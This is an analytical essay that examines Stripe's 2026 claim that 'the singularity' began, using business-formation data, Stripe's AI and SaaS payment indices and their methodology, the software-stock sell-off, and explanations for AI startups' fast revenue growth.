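On 19 August 2026 Stripe told its investors in a letter that it was buying OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to different AI models. *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) puts the price at more than $8 billion. Stripe also wrote that it had decided 1 January marked "the beginning of the singularity", which drew more attention than the purchase.

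The word "singularity" usually refers to a point at which AI begins to improve beyond human control or understanding. In August, Stripe used it in a milder sense, to describe "a large inflection in long-run trends" that it had seen, such as a huge increase in the rate of new firm creation. Collison had already used the word on 29 April, when he opened Sessions by calling the date "day 119 of the singularity" and admitted to being a little tongue in cheek.

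In the letter, Stripe reported that its net revenue rose by 41% in the first half of the year, but it gave no figures for firm creation. Stripe also conceded that businesses on its platform grow faster than the wider economy partly because innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe.

*Stripe 拒絕 IPO 策略* (林, 2026) cites an analysis by The Decoder, a technology news site, that the singularity may be a convenient reason for Stripe to stay private, which spares it from publishing its accounts. Stripe called private ownership "a growing advantage" in the same letter. This motive might explain why Stripe chose the word "singularity", but it has no bearing on whether people are founding more companies.

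FT Alphaville, the Financial Times's markets blog, raised the more substantial objection that Stripe discusses the singularity only in terms of company formation, while AI's effects on productivity and employment are still barely visible. It suggested that Stripe might be seeing a surge of entrepreneurs missing from national statistics, or might be seeing "an epidemic of startups without customers".

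Data from outside Stripe confirm that the number of new companies is rising. Registered Agents Inc, which tracks company filings in the 50 US states, counted 2.9 million new businesses from January to May, the strongest start to any year in its records (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New Business Formation is Surging–Again*, 2026). However, the surge began before Stripe's date for the singularity. Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank (2026), in *The age of the solopreneur*, a post on Stripe's economics site, find that US business applications began to accelerate again in late 2024.

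Few of these businesses are likely to hire anyone. Tedeschi and his co-authors report that applications from businesses likely to become employers have stayed roughly flat while total applications have surged. The Census Bureau (2026) projects that applications filed in February 2026 will produce 28,994 new employers within a year, 3.2% fewer than it projected from January's applications. Registered Agents counted about 580,000 new businesses a month, twenty times as many, but the ratio is rough because the two sources count different filings.

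O'Trakoun (2026), in *Application Accepted*, cites his Richmond Fed colleague Chen Yeh's finding that the surge in business applications during the pandemic contributed to new business establishments and job creation. A surge made up mostly of one-person businesses may add fewer jobs.

### Do the new companies have customers?

Stripe had published its best evidence against the "startups without customers" objection two months before the objection appeared. To test whether fraudulent or inactive businesses were inflating the numbers, Tedeschi and colleagues looked at the share of businesses that took in a total of $1 million within a year of going live on Stripe. That share was roughly 30% higher for the 2025 cohort than for the 2023 cohort, and about three times as high as for the 2019 cohort. They argue that an influx of inactive businesses should have lowered this share.

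This measure is better than the ones in the annual letter because it is a share, which doesn't rise automatically when more new companies join, and because it gives every company a year to reach the milestone. It may understate the 2025 cohort's share, since companies that joined in the second half of that year had not completed their first year when the post appeared in June 2026.

Even so, the figure doesn't rule out a growing number of companies without customers, because few companies reach $1 million in a year. In an invented example, 1,000 businesses join Stripe in 2023; 10 reach $1 million and 400 never sell anything. In 2025, 2,000 join; 26 reach $1 million and 1,100 never sell anything. The share reaching $1 million rises by 30%, from 1% to 1.3%, while the share that never sells anything rises from 40% to 55%. The falling median among solo founders would fit this pattern. And if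 "going live" means taking a first payment, the calculation leaves out businesses that never sell anything.

The Atlas figure for first customers is a more direct answer. If 20% of startups charge someone within 30 days, compared with 8% in 2020, more ordinary startups are finding a customer early, even after some allowance for the change in paperwork. But both replies describe companies that started by 2025, while Stripe's claim is about a break on 1 January 2026. For companies founded since then, Stripe has offered only the chart and the fivefold total.

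Stripe counts payments, while national output counts the value that each business adds, so having paying customers doesn't show how much a company adds to output. If an app maker bills its users $100 and pays $60 of that to an AI developer, and both use Stripe, the payments come to $160, but the two companies have added at most $100 to output. Sales that a new company takes from an old one may add nothing. John Collison argued at Sessions that productivity gains can lag far behind a technology, as they did after Edison began supplying electricity to lower Manhattan in 1882. Factories had to be redesigned first, and productivity growth accelerated only in the 1910s. That history is a good reason not to expect quick results, but the statistics would also be flat if AI were having little effect.

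The cohort figures also cast doubt on the idea of a sudden change, because new companies were already getting faster before most AI products existed. If the 2025 share is three times the 2019 share and 1.3 times the 2023 share, then the 2023 share was about 2.3 times the 2019 share. The share grew by an average of about 23% a year from 2019 to 2023 and 14% a year from 2023 to 2025. a1engineering's *Highlights from Stripe's annual 2023 letter* reports a similar result from that earlier period, that startups founded in 2022 were 57% more likely to process $1 million in their first year than those founded in 2019.

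### Which figures compare AI with SaaS?

| Finding | Companies counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Grew about 50% faster | All that joined Stripe in 2025 | All that joined in 2024 |
| Twice as many at $10 million ARR within three months | All that launched in 2025 | All that launched in 2024 |
| 20% had a customer within 30 days | Atlas startups of 2025 | Atlas startups of 2020 (8%) |
| Median six-month revenue up 39% | Atlas startups of 2025 | Atlas startups of 2024 |
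| Heading for five times the revenue | Atlas startups of 2026 | Atlas startups of 2025 |
| Share reaching $1 million in a year up 30% | All that went live in 2025 | All that went live in 2023 |
| Grew 120%, then 175% | "Top" AI companies | Their own revenue a year earlier |

None of these comparisons is against SaaS companies. Only the growth rates from Sessions are specifically about AI companies, and Josebachvili gave no matching rate for SaaS. John Collison said at the same conference that SaaS payment volumes were "a good chunk higher" than before January's fall in software shares, but he gave no number. The growth rates therefore support the view that leading AI companies are growing very fast, but they don't show how much faster than SaaS companies.

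The other findings could still reflect AI indirectly, if a growing share of new companies sell it. In the Atlas review, 42% of founders said in 2025 that they were building AI startups, up from 33% in 2024. That shift alone would explain little. If AI startups earned twice as much as other companies in both years, their larger share would raise average revenue by about 7%. Most of a 39% rise would then have to come from higher average revenue among AI startups, other companies or both, and Stripe did not report which.

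The factor of two comes from Carey's analysis, which has the closest thing to a direct test. Among solo-founded Atlas startups from 2022 and 2023, AI-native ones had made almost twice as much revenue as the others after two years. They were ahead from about the middle of the range up to the 95th percentile, but at the 99th the two groups were nearly level. Because both groups started in the same years, inflation and easier online payment can't account for the difference. But the comparison group includes every other kind of solo-founded startup, not just SaaS companies.

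## Is the typical AI business growing faster, or only the leaders?

Stripe economist Ernie Tedeschi reports that AI businesses are growing faster than SaaS businesses both in aggregate, where large companies count most, and at the median, where every business counts equally. He compares growth rates over the same 52 weeks, which Stripe's earlier milestone comparisons and conference figures did not do. The rates, published in November 2026, come from his two weekly indices. The SaaS Index, launched in September, covers about 72,000 software businesses outside AI, and the AI Index covers nearly 20,000 AI businesses.

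| Group | Growth over the 52 weeks to 8 November 2026 | Months to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI businesses, aggregate | 103% | 12 |
| SaaS businesses, aggregate | 33% | 29 |
| AI businesses, median | 41% | 24 |
| SaaS businesses, median | 15% | 60 |

The last column assumes that growth continues at the same pace. If payments grow by a fraction g in a year, the number of months they take to double is

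12 × ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the AI aggregate, g is 1.03 and the answer is 11.7 months.

AI businesses double their payments about two and a half times as fast as SaaS businesses, both at the median and in aggregate, so their lead isn't confined to a few large companies. But the typical AI business grows much more slowly than the largest ones. Its payments take twice as long to double as those of all AI businesses combined, and its 41% growth is only a little above the 33% for SaaS as a whole. In April, Stripe reported 175% growth for "top" AI companies, which is more than four times the median rate.

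### How Stripe builds the indices

A business enters the AI Index if Stripe currently classifies it as an AI company and has a record of its web domain and the date of its first charge. A company's classification can change when its product does. Josebachvili told Stripe's conference that Replit, a developer-tools company almost ten years old, changed its product when AI coding agents took off and then grew very fast. If Stripe now classifies a company like that as AI, its older payments count towards AI too. SaaS companies that succeed by rebuilding around AI would then leave the SaaS group, widening the gap between the indices.

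Stripe adds up each company's payments from Monday to Sunday, after refunds. Tedeschi then limits any one company to 5% of the week's total. If a single AI developer received half of all payments and grew by 200% in a year while every other company grew by 50%, total payments would rise by 125%. With the developer's weight cut to 5%, growth would be below 60%. The cap prevents one company from determining the result, but ten companies at the cap could still make up half of the total.

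Stripe then compares each week with the one before using a Fisher index, which is the square root of the product of two ratios. One ratio covers the businesses that had payments in the earlier week, and the other covers those that had payments in the later week. If a business has no payments in one of the two weeks, Stripe enters zero for that week.

Take an invented week with three businesses and no cap.

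| Business | Earlier week | Later week |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 120 |
| B | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

A and B had payments in the earlier week, and their combined payments rose from 110 to 120, a ratio of 1.09. A and C had payments in the later week, and their combined payments rose from 100 to 130, a ratio of 1.30. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 1.19, so the index rises by 19%. Stripe repeats the calculation for each pair of weeks and multiplies the results together, which is called chaining. Growth of 103% in a year requires an average weekly ratio of only about 1.014.

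To calculate the median, Tedeschi uses only businesses with payments in both weeks. He divides each business's later payments by its earlier payments, takes the median of these ratios, and multiplies the medians for successive pairs of weeks together. In the example, only A has payments in both weeks, so the median is 1.20.

Finally, he removes seasonal swings and smooths the series to show its trend. He estimates the seasonal pattern from all the data, so new weeks can change earlier figures. November's growth rates may look slightly different by spring.

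### Why the aggregate and the median differ

Some of the gap between 103% and 41% probably reflects the difference between large companies and small ones, but part of it may come from how the two calculations handle businesses that open or close.

In the three-business example, total payments rose from 110 to 130, a ratio of 1.18, and payments to A, the only business active in both weeks, rose by a ratio of 1.20. The index result of 1.19 falls between them, and it always will, because the two pairs of ratios have the same product:

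120/110 × 130/100 = 130/110 × 120/100

The Fisher index is thus the geometric mean of growth in total payments and growth among businesses active in both weeks. New businesses raise only the first. The published method roughly halves the effect of businesses joining or leaving Stripe, although Tedeschi describes the index as unaffected by them from week to week. If no existing business grew or left, and new ones added 0.5% to total payments every week, the total would rise by about 30% in a year and the index by about 14%.

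The aggregate index can therefore grow faster than the median even when all the businesses are the same size. Suppose ten equal businesses each grow by 1% in a week, and an eleventh of the same size opens. The median rises by 1% and the aggregate index by about 6%.

Henry Zhang, commenting on Tedeschi's post, raised the same objection. He argued that the gap partly reflects concentration and survival, and asked how much of the recent slowdown came from surviving businesses and how much from turnover. Stripe could answer him by publishing a second aggregate for businesses active in both weeks. This aggregate would also narrow the gap between 103% and 33% if AI attracts more newcomers relative to its size than SaaS does.

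The median avoids the problem of newcomers, but it doesn't fully count business failures. A business that closes affects the median while its payments are shrinking, but drops out when they reach zero, before its final fall is counted. If AI businesses fail more often than SaaS businesses, the median overstates their growth relative to SaaS.

The 41% figure also doesn't mean that the middle AI business grew by 41% over the year, because a different business can be in the middle each week. Suppose three businesses each lose 10% of their payments in a different week and grow by 1% in the other two. Median weekly growth is 1% every week, so the chained median rises by about 3% over the three weeks, although every business shrinks by about 8%. If each business has one unusually good week instead, the chained median understates growth. Payments to small businesses are often irregular, so this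 could matter, but nothing published shows whether the 41% is too high or too low. The median of each business's growth over the full 52 weeks would be a useful check.

Age may also explain some of AI's lead. AI businesses are probably younger on average, and young businesses often grow quickly from a small base. Suppose young businesses grow by 60% a year and older ones by 10%, whatever they sell. If young businesses take half of all AI payments but only a tenth of SaaS payments, AI payments grow by 35% and SaaS payments by 15% purely because of age. Tedeschi split SaaS businesses by age and found particularly fast growth among those less than a year past their first charge. Comparing those with AI businesses of the same age would be fairer than using either row of headline figures.

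Age probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Carey compared solo founders who started in the same years and found that AI-native startups had still earned almost twice as much as the others after two years.

### A fast summer, then a slowdown

Growth in the AI aggregate has slowed. Its annualized rate was about 80% over the 13 weeks to 8 November, down from 140% a few months earlier. Over the latest 26 weeks it was 108%. An annualized rate of 80% means a rise of about 16% over 13 weeks, and 140% means about 24%.

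If the rates all come from the same series, they show roughly when growth was fastest. The 26-week rate of 108% a year implies that AI payments rose about 44% in half a year. Removing the last 13 weeks leaves a rise of about 24% in the 13 weeks before them, from mid-May to early August, which is a pace of 140% a year. From November 2025 to May 2026, the pace was a little under 100% a year. Growth therefore sped up in early summer and has since slowed to 80% a year, somewhat below its pace before mid-May. At that rate, AI payments would double in 14 months.

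Tedeschi describes the typical AI business's growth as consistent throughout 2026, so the slowdown must have come mainly from larger businesses, or from fewer newcomers or more closures. He calls the slowdown only "perhaps some signs of cooling". It covers just one quarter, and Stripe may revise the data.

### The American lead

AI businesses in the United States grew by roughly 104% over the year, compared with 83% in the United Kingdom, 67% in the European Union and 76% in the rest of the world. At those rates, payments double in about 12 months in the United States and 16 months in the EU. Tedeschi sorts businesses by where they are based, so a Berlin company that sells mostly to Americans counts as European. The figures are therefore a poor guide to where demand for AI is growing fastest.

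The United States also led Stripe's older index of startup revenue, even with AI startups removed. PPC Land reports that by late 2025 the US score was about 1,400 with AI startups and roughly 1,100 without them, while the European Union's was near 600. Some of the regional gap in AI growth may therefore come from advantages that American software companies have in general.

The companies that grow fastest are also more common in the United States. *Europe vs the US* (Rama, 2026) compares businesses on Stripe that sell AI applications but don't train their own models. The American businesses together take in about seven times as much as those in the European Union, mostly because there are roughly five times as many of them. They are only about 50% larger on average.

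Rama finds that American and European AI companies are about equally likely to reach $100,000 in revenue, but the American ones are more than twice as likely to pass $1 million within 12 months of signing up. Only about 0.5% of the American companies do so, compared with about 0.2% of those in Europe and the United Kingdom. The American companies that pass $1 million in that time bring in a disproportionate share of revenue.

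### Why the indices don't give a time to a milestone

Rama's figures show how many companies reach a fixed amount of revenue by a deadline. The two indices cannot show this because they use only the ratio of each week's payments to the previous week's, not the amount paid. A business that grows from $100 to $110 a week has the same ratio as one that grows from $1 million to $1.1 million.

How long a business takes to reach a milestone also depends on its starting revenue. At the AI median growth rate of 41% a year, a business with a run rate of $500,000 reaches $1 million in about two years, while one with $50,000 needs almost nine. Each Stripe index includes companies of all ages, so the rates don't show how fast startups grow in their early months, when they may grow many times over.

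Compared with these rates, the companies in Stripe's milestone studies grew unusually fast. Going from $1 million to $30 million takes almost five doublings, which would take nearly five years at the AI aggregate's pace and about ten at the median pace. The top hundred AI companies went from their first sale to $30 million in a median of about 20 months.

Rama did not publish the share of SaaS companies that pass $1 million in their first year, so it is unclear whether one in 200 is a high rate for software or an ordinary one. Stripe could settle this by calculating the same percentage for SaaS companies that signed up in the same months.

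### Software shares fell while SaaS payments grew

Tedeschi built the SaaS Index to examine the "SaaSpocalypse", traders' nickname for a fall in software shares at the start of 2026. One trigger was a legal plug-in that Anthropic released for Claude. Toby Ogg, an analyst at JP Morgan, said software companies faced competition from AI-native firms and from customers building their own tools (Reuters, *Global software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption*, 2026). A widely held software fund had already lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008 (Axios, *The AI disruption in software is here*, 2026).

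Another worry was per-seat pricing. If AI lets five employees do the work of ten, a customer may cancel five subscriptions without switching to another product. A Piper Sandler analyst quoted by Axios feared that talk of "seat-compression" would limit how much investors would pay for software shares.

Jose (2026) reports in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* that the S&P 500 software and services index fell more than 26% between late January and its low in April. Yet growth in payments to SaaS businesses on Stripe sped up while investors were selling. Tedeschi finds that these payments rose by 14% from the start of May to the end of December 2025, and by another 21% in a period of the same length from January, which are annual rates of about 22% and 33%.

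Large companies did better than typical ones during the sell-off. Growth at the median SaaS business slowed from late 2025 and stayed slow while shares were falling. It then picked up sharply, and by September the median index was back on its earlier trend. The aggregate alone doesn't show the weak months that many small software companies had.

Other Stripe data also point to a healthy SaaS industry, though less directly. Stripe's *SaaS platforms are surging despite the SaaSpocalypse* reports that the number of new platform businesses, which provide software that other businesses use to run their core operations, rose 182% in a year. These new businesses may have few customers so far.

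Growth in payments to both AI and SaaS businesses sped up during the first half of 2026, so customers seem to have bought AI products in addition to their existing software, at least for now. If AI companies were taking SaaS companies' customers on a large scale, growth in payments to SaaS businesses should have slowed as payments to AI businesses doubled.

SaaS companies may also be benefiting from AI. Tedeschi tracks signs that businesses use AI tools with Stripe, such as requests from coding agents. At the beginning of 2026, mature SaaS businesses were five percentage points more likely than young ones to show such signs. By September the young ones were four points ahead, and he suggests this may help explain their faster growth. The link between AI use and growth is only a correlation, and growing companies may try more tools. But if AI helps SaaS companies build and sell software, comparing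 them with AI companies understates what AI contributes to software revenue.

The investors may still have been right even though SaaS payments are growing. Tedeschi's figures are not adjusted for inflation, so a SaaS company that raises its prices looks healthier even if it gains no customers. SaaS might also have grown faster without competition from AI. The index covers tens of thousands of mostly small businesses, while the shares that fell belonged to large listed companies, many of which collect much of their revenue outside Stripe.

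Ogg told Reuters that investors were mainly concerned about growth beyond the usual three-year forecasts, which eight months of payments data can't test. Many customers are tied to annual contracts, and replacing the software that runs a company's payroll or sales takes time even when a cheaper option exists.

Software shares have since recovered. On 6 October the S&P software index reached its highest level since November 2025, and analysts' forecast for the sector's 2026 earnings growth had risen from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%, Jose reports. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management, an American fund manager, expects the real test for traditional software companies to come in the second half of 2027, when more data-centre capacity could make AI coding a bigger threat to them.

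## Why would AI startups gain revenue faster?

At Stripe's 2026 conference, Josebachvili described four patterns behind the growth of leading AI companies: they build faster, sell abroad from the start, charge in new ways and take on large business customers early. All four could help explain why AI startups outpaced the SaaS companies of 2018. But today's non-AI software companies can do most of the same things, and payments to them grew by only 33% in a year, compared with 103% for AI businesses. Only a cause that favours AI companies in particular can explain that gap. It might be demand for AI products, or some less flattering features of how money moves through the industry.

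### Faster building

AI coding agents can write and test software from a description, so a founder can have something to sell before hiring engineers. Josebachvili said builders on platforms such as Replit and Vercel, which have Stripe's payments built in, now get their first paying customer in under six weeks, and that each month's new builders do so faster than the previous month's. Releases of iPhone apps were declining in 2024, then jumped by 24% in a month once coding agents arrived. The share of founders with technical backgrounds rose by seven percentage points in a year, so the tools aren't attracting only amateurs.

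Some of the month-to-month improvement could be an illusion because the slower builders in recent groups haven't made a first sale yet. Stripe's milestone medians could be skewed in the same way. Built-in payments also removed a step for everyone on these platforms, whatever they were selling.

Building products faster can't directly explain Stripe's best-known result, because Stripe measures the median times to $1 million from the first sale. A startup that builds its product in six weeks instead of a year doesn't reach $1 million sooner by that measure unless it also improves the product faster once it has customers.

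The gains from AI coding tools also shrink between writing code and releasing a product. In *Writing vs shipping code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's internal records. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one from the same week a year earlier. The tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, according to MIT Sloan, but adopters had only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

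The best evidence that AI raises startups' revenue is a randomized experiment on 515 high-growth startups, reported in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026). All the startups received AI models, credits for using them, and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the others attended general entrepreneurship workshops.

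The startups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. One of them automated its bidding for contracts, from checking compliance to setting prices, and went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue during the ten-week programme. Both groups had the same tools, so the experiment measures the value of knowing where to use AI. The gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, so the typical startup probably gained less than the 1.9 ratio suggests.

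The experiment supports the idea that using AI helps a startup grow, whatever it sells. That could explain why startups of all kinds gain revenue faster than they did in 2018. It is a weaker explanation for why AI companies outpace current SaaS companies, since SaaS founders use coding agents too.

*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines business registrations across China after ChatGPT's release. Registrations rose most in areas that already had more people with AI skills, and this effect accounted for 6% of all new firms. The increase came entirely from small firms, and the new firms had less capital and fewer founders. AI therefore seems to have made starting a company cheaper, but the study doesn't measure the firms' later sales.

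### Selling abroad at once

An AI tool that runs in a browser can find customers in many countries without a local office. Josebachvili said that the fastest-growing SaaS companies of a few years ago reached 25 countries in their first year and 50 by their third. The figures for AI companies in 2025 were 42 and 120.

A long list of countries may be a result of fast growth as well as a cause. If 0.5% of a product's customers live in a certain country, the chance that a company with n customers has at least one there is

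1 − 0.995^n

That is 39% for a company with 100 customers and over 99% for one with 1,000. A company that gains customers quickly for any reason will also reach new countries quickly.

Leading AI companies now earn 48% of their revenue outside their home market, up from 33% three years ago. For every $100 of sales at home, a company with a 33% foreign share earns $149 in total, and one with a 48% share earns $192, or 29% more. If revenue grows 10% a month, the extra 29% would bring each milestone forward by a little under three months.

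That is most of the four-month gap at $1 million, but only a small part of the gap of more than 40 months at $30 million. The calculation assumes that SaaS companies in 2018 earned about a third of their revenue abroad, but Josebachvili gave no figure for them.

Foreign sales have also grown outside AI. Stripe's Atlas review shows that from 2017 to 2024, the median new company sold in one country during its first six months. In 2025, it sold in two. Shopify's *The Entrepreneur Effect* (2026) reports that cross-border sales on its e-commerce platform have risen by 186% since 2022, compared with 110% for all economic activity it attributes to the platform and its users. Cross-border sales therefore rose by about 36% relative to that total. The foreign share of AI companies' revenue rose by about 45% over a slightly shorter period. Much of that increase may come from international selling becoming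 easier in general.

One part of this explanation is local pricing, which Stripe promotes commercially. Josebachvili said that local pricing raises cross-border revenue by 18%, which would add about 9% to the total revenue of a company that makes 48% of its sales abroad. She didn't say whether the 18% came from a controlled test, and companies that set local prices may also put more effort into foreign markets in other ways.

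### Charging by usage

Usage-based pricing lets a customer's bill rise without a new contract or another sales call. For example, two hypothetical software companies each have a customer with 20 engineers. One charges $30 per engineer per month. The other charges $20 per engineer per month plus usage, which comes to $200 in January and grows by 15% a month.

| Month | Per-seat subscription | Subscription plus usage |
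|---|---|---|
| January | $600 | $400 + $200 = $600 |
| June | $600 | $400 + $402 = $802 |
| December | $600 | $400 + $930 = $1,330 |

By December the second company earns more than twice as much from the same 20 people. The first would have to sell about 24 more seats to catch up, and its customer may not have enough employees to use them.

Josebachvili's example was Replit, which began with flat subscriptions and added credits as AI became central to its product. But Replit changed its product at the same time, so its fast growth doesn't show how much the pricing contributed. Two in three companies on the Forbes AI 50 charge for usage, but Stripe did not compare their growth with that of the remaining third, so this figure doesn't show the effect of pricing either. Growth may also lead companies to charge for usage, because those whose customers already use more each month have the most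 to gain from it.

Stripe argues in *Five monetization trends from global pricing leaders* that some SaaS companies hesitate to move existing customers to metered bills because they focus on ARR and fear losing predictable subscription revenue. This reluctance could help explain why AI startups are ahead of SaaS companies now. However, Stripe sells the billing software that companies need to charge for usage, so it benefits if they take its advice.

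Usage charges can also slow a company's growth when prices fall. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the average price of AI tokens fell by 21% in a month, based on spending data from Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software to American businesses. After a drop that size, a customer would have to use about 27% more tokens to keep its bill the same. In October, businesses' spending rose by only 2.1% on OpenAI's tokens and 0.5% on Anthropic's, even though the number of tokens was growing faster.

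### Earlier sales to large companies

A single contract worth $100,000 a year brings in about as much as 417 individual subscriptions at $20 a month. Software companies traditionally won small customers first and built a sales team for large ones years later. Josebachvili said this shift to large customers used to take a decade and now happens in the first year.

Her main case was Cursor, which launched in 2023 as a product developers could sign up for themselves. It later added a sales team to sell to large companies, and its run rate rose from $1 billion to $2 billion in three months. Because self-service came first, enterprise sales can't explain Cursor's earliest revenue. But they could matter much more at $30 million and above, where Stripe finds the largest gap between AI and SaaS companies.

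Josebachvili did not say how much of Cursor's revenue comes from large companies. As broader evidence, she said that every AI founder she talks to is hiring a chief revenue officer, but they may be doing so because their sales are already rising. Large companies may also be signing contracts sooner because their employees already use the product. In that case, the sales team is turning existing demand into larger contracts more than creating new demand.

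### Demand for AI

Demand is the simplest explanation for AI companies growing faster than SaaS companies with the same tools and markets. The number of consumers who buy AI products through Link, Stripe's service for saving payment details, rose from just under 6 million to over 14 million in a year. Link's top buyers of AI now spend $371 a month on it, up from $140.

Some of the increase could come from more shoppers using Link or more AI companies offering it at checkout. Revenue is the number of buyers multiplied by what each one spends, so a rise in both shows how revenue grew but not why people wanted to buy.

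Other data confirm that spending is high, but only among a few people. ClawBeat's *Few people pay for AI, but those who do spend big* (2026) summarizes figures that a16z published from panels of US consumers. Only 4.5% of these consumers pay for a leading AI service such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The top 1% of spenders pay about $900 a month each and provide nearly a fifth of the revenue, which implies an average of a little over $45 across all spenders. Link's $371 therefore describes unusually heavy users.

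*2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) estimates business spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the total a year earlier. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and benefits from a large estimate. But in Kharazian's data, the median business spends only $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the median among the top 1% of spenders is $10,200. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that he can assign to a department.

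This pattern fits the success of Cursor, Lovable and Replit, which all sell tools for making software. A startup can grow very fast if a small group of customers will spend heavily on its product. It may have less success with a product for accountants or shop managers, even if it builds, prices and exports it in the same way.

### Revenue passed on to computing suppliers

Many AI startups pay a model developer each time a customer uses their product. Stripe counts the whole customer payment, including the part the startup passes on to the developer. A startup can so gain revenue quickly by reselling computing at little more than cost. This was harder for SaaS companies because hosting made up a smaller part of what they sold.

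Counting only what a company keeps after these costs could reverse Stripe's result at $1 million. With illustrative gross margins of 80% for a SaaS company and 40% for an AI company, the SaaS company keeps $800,000 from its first $1 million in revenue, and the AI company needs $2 million in revenue to keep as much. At 10% growth a month, revenue doubles in about seven months, so an AI startup that reached $1 million after 11 months would reach $2 million after about 18. The median SaaS company reached $1 million after 15 months. Seven extra months would make little difference to the gap at $30 million.

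Tedeschi's AI Index also double-counts pass-through revenue. If a customer pays a startup through Stripe and the startup pays a model developer through Stripe, the index includes both payments. This inflates the total, but it raises the growth rate only if AI companies spend a growing share of their revenue on one another.

### AI companies and investors as customers

Some AI revenue begins as an investment by the seller. Bloomberg Government's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) defines a circular deal as a company investing in a business that then becomes a significant customer. Tech Policy Press' *What Regulators Should Do About the AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* gives the example of Microsoft, which reportedly made much of its investment in OpenAI as credits for Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI spent the credits on training models, and Microsoft recorded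 the usage as revenue.

Deals like this add to the sales of cloud and chip companies, but they don't directly explain why a startup such as Lovable gains customers. More relevant to startups, venture investors may be funding both the seller and its buyers. If an investor funds ten startups that buy AI tools from each other, all ten could report rising revenue before anyone outside the group has paid for anything.

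AI companies rely heavily on venture-backed customers. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in Ramp's data. *Bubble update* (Mark, 2026) cites figures from the investment firm Apollo showing that about 80% of those top spenders have venture backing, compared with 13% of median spenders. If the venture-backed top spenders spend as much on average as the other top spenders, they provide about 64% of the two companies' revenue in the data.

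A new supplier can reach a revenue milestone with only a few such customers. A 20-person startup that spends $10,200 per employee on AI each month spends $204,000 a month in total. If it gives half of that to one new supplier, the supplier passes $1 million in annualized revenue with a single customer.

But venture backing doesn't prove that a startup buys AI tools with investors' money. A startup with strong sales may pay for them out of revenue, and they may be worth the price. Ramp's customers also aren't a random sample of American businesses. SaaS companies sold to venture-backed startups too, so circular demand explains AI's lead only if AI companies depend on it more than SaaS companies did. Neither Kharazian nor Apollo gives a figure for SaaS.

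One possible reason, which Stripe suggests in its Atlas review, is that founders can now do more with less capital. Median early revenue rose in 2025, while the share of startups that raised money within three months of incorporating fell from 3.1% to 2.2%. Stripe concludes that speed to revenue doesn't depend only on outside funding.

The share of startups that raised money early fell mostly because there were more startups. Atlas incorporations rose by 36%, so for every 1,000 startups in 2024 there were 1,360 in 2025. At the reported rates, about 31 of the 1,000 raised money early, compared with about 30 of the 1,360. Stripe also cites data from Carta, which manages share records for startups, showing that the number of the earliest investment deals was similarly flat in the first half of 2025.

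Money from Atlas startups' own investors can hardly explain a change in the median, since about 97% of the startups had no early funding in either year. But a startup that raised money in its fourth month would count as unfunded, even though Stripe measured revenue over six months. The leading AI companies that Stripe compared with SaaS companies are also a very different group from the Atlas startups, and many have raised large sums.

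An experiment by Kim, Kim and Koning independently supports the view that startups can grow with less capital. Startups that learned how others had reorganized around AI earned more than the control group, and their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower. Their demand for labour did not change. These results make it less likely that fast-growing startups are simply buying growth with investors' money, but their customers could still be spending money from investors.

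## What does Mercor's growth show beside Stripe's data?

Mercor is an extreme case of a startup that grows by selling to AI companies. Its run rate rose from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months of 2026, while the leading AI companies on Stripe took a median of about 20 months to reach $30 million. But Mercor sells people's work, not software subscriptions, and its growth up to $30 million was not unusually fast by Stripe's standard.

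### The reports of July 2026

*AI初创公司收入加速狂飙 最快4个月ARR翻倍* (2026), published on 9 July by the Chinese financial news site 中财网, lists companies that were taking less and less time to reach their next revenue milestone. It covers Mercor, Anthropic, Sierra (which makes AI agents for customer service), Glean (which sells AI search to companies), and two older software companies that have built AI into their products, Gusto in human resources and Clio in legal services. It names no source for its figures.

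The same day, in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, Lazarus (2026) quoted Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, as calling the company's rise from $1 million to $2 billion in 24 months "the fastest growth trajectory ever". Neither article mentions Stripe, nor does The Next Web's piece on Mercor's valuation, so none of them compares Mercor's growth with Stripe's medians.

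| Company | Reported run rates | Implied growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $500 million in September 2025, $1 billion five months later, $2 billion four months after that | 15%, then 19% |
| Anthropic | $4 billion in July 2025, $9 billion at year-end, $30 billion around early April, $47 billion in late May | about 16%, then over 40%, then over 25% |
| Sierra | $100 million after seven quarters, $200 million after two more | 12% in the last two quarters |
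| Glean | $100 million to $200 million in nine months, $300 million six months later | 8%, then 7% |

Reaching the next $100 million sooner doesn't mean that a company is growing faster, because $100 million is a smaller percentage of a larger company. If a company takes nine months to go from $100 million to $200 million and keeps the same growth rate, the time it needs to reach $300 million is

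9 × ln 1.5 / ln 2 = 5.3 months

Glean took six months, so its growth slowed slightly even though the milestone came sooner. Anthropic's growth did speed up compared with 2025, and so did Mercor's for a few months.

Clio's figures don't show whether its growth has slowed. It passed $200 million in mid-2024, doubled to $400 million by the end of an unspecified year, and recently reached $500 million. If that year was 2025, Clio grew by about 4% a month both before and after. If it was 2024, growth has slowed sharply since.

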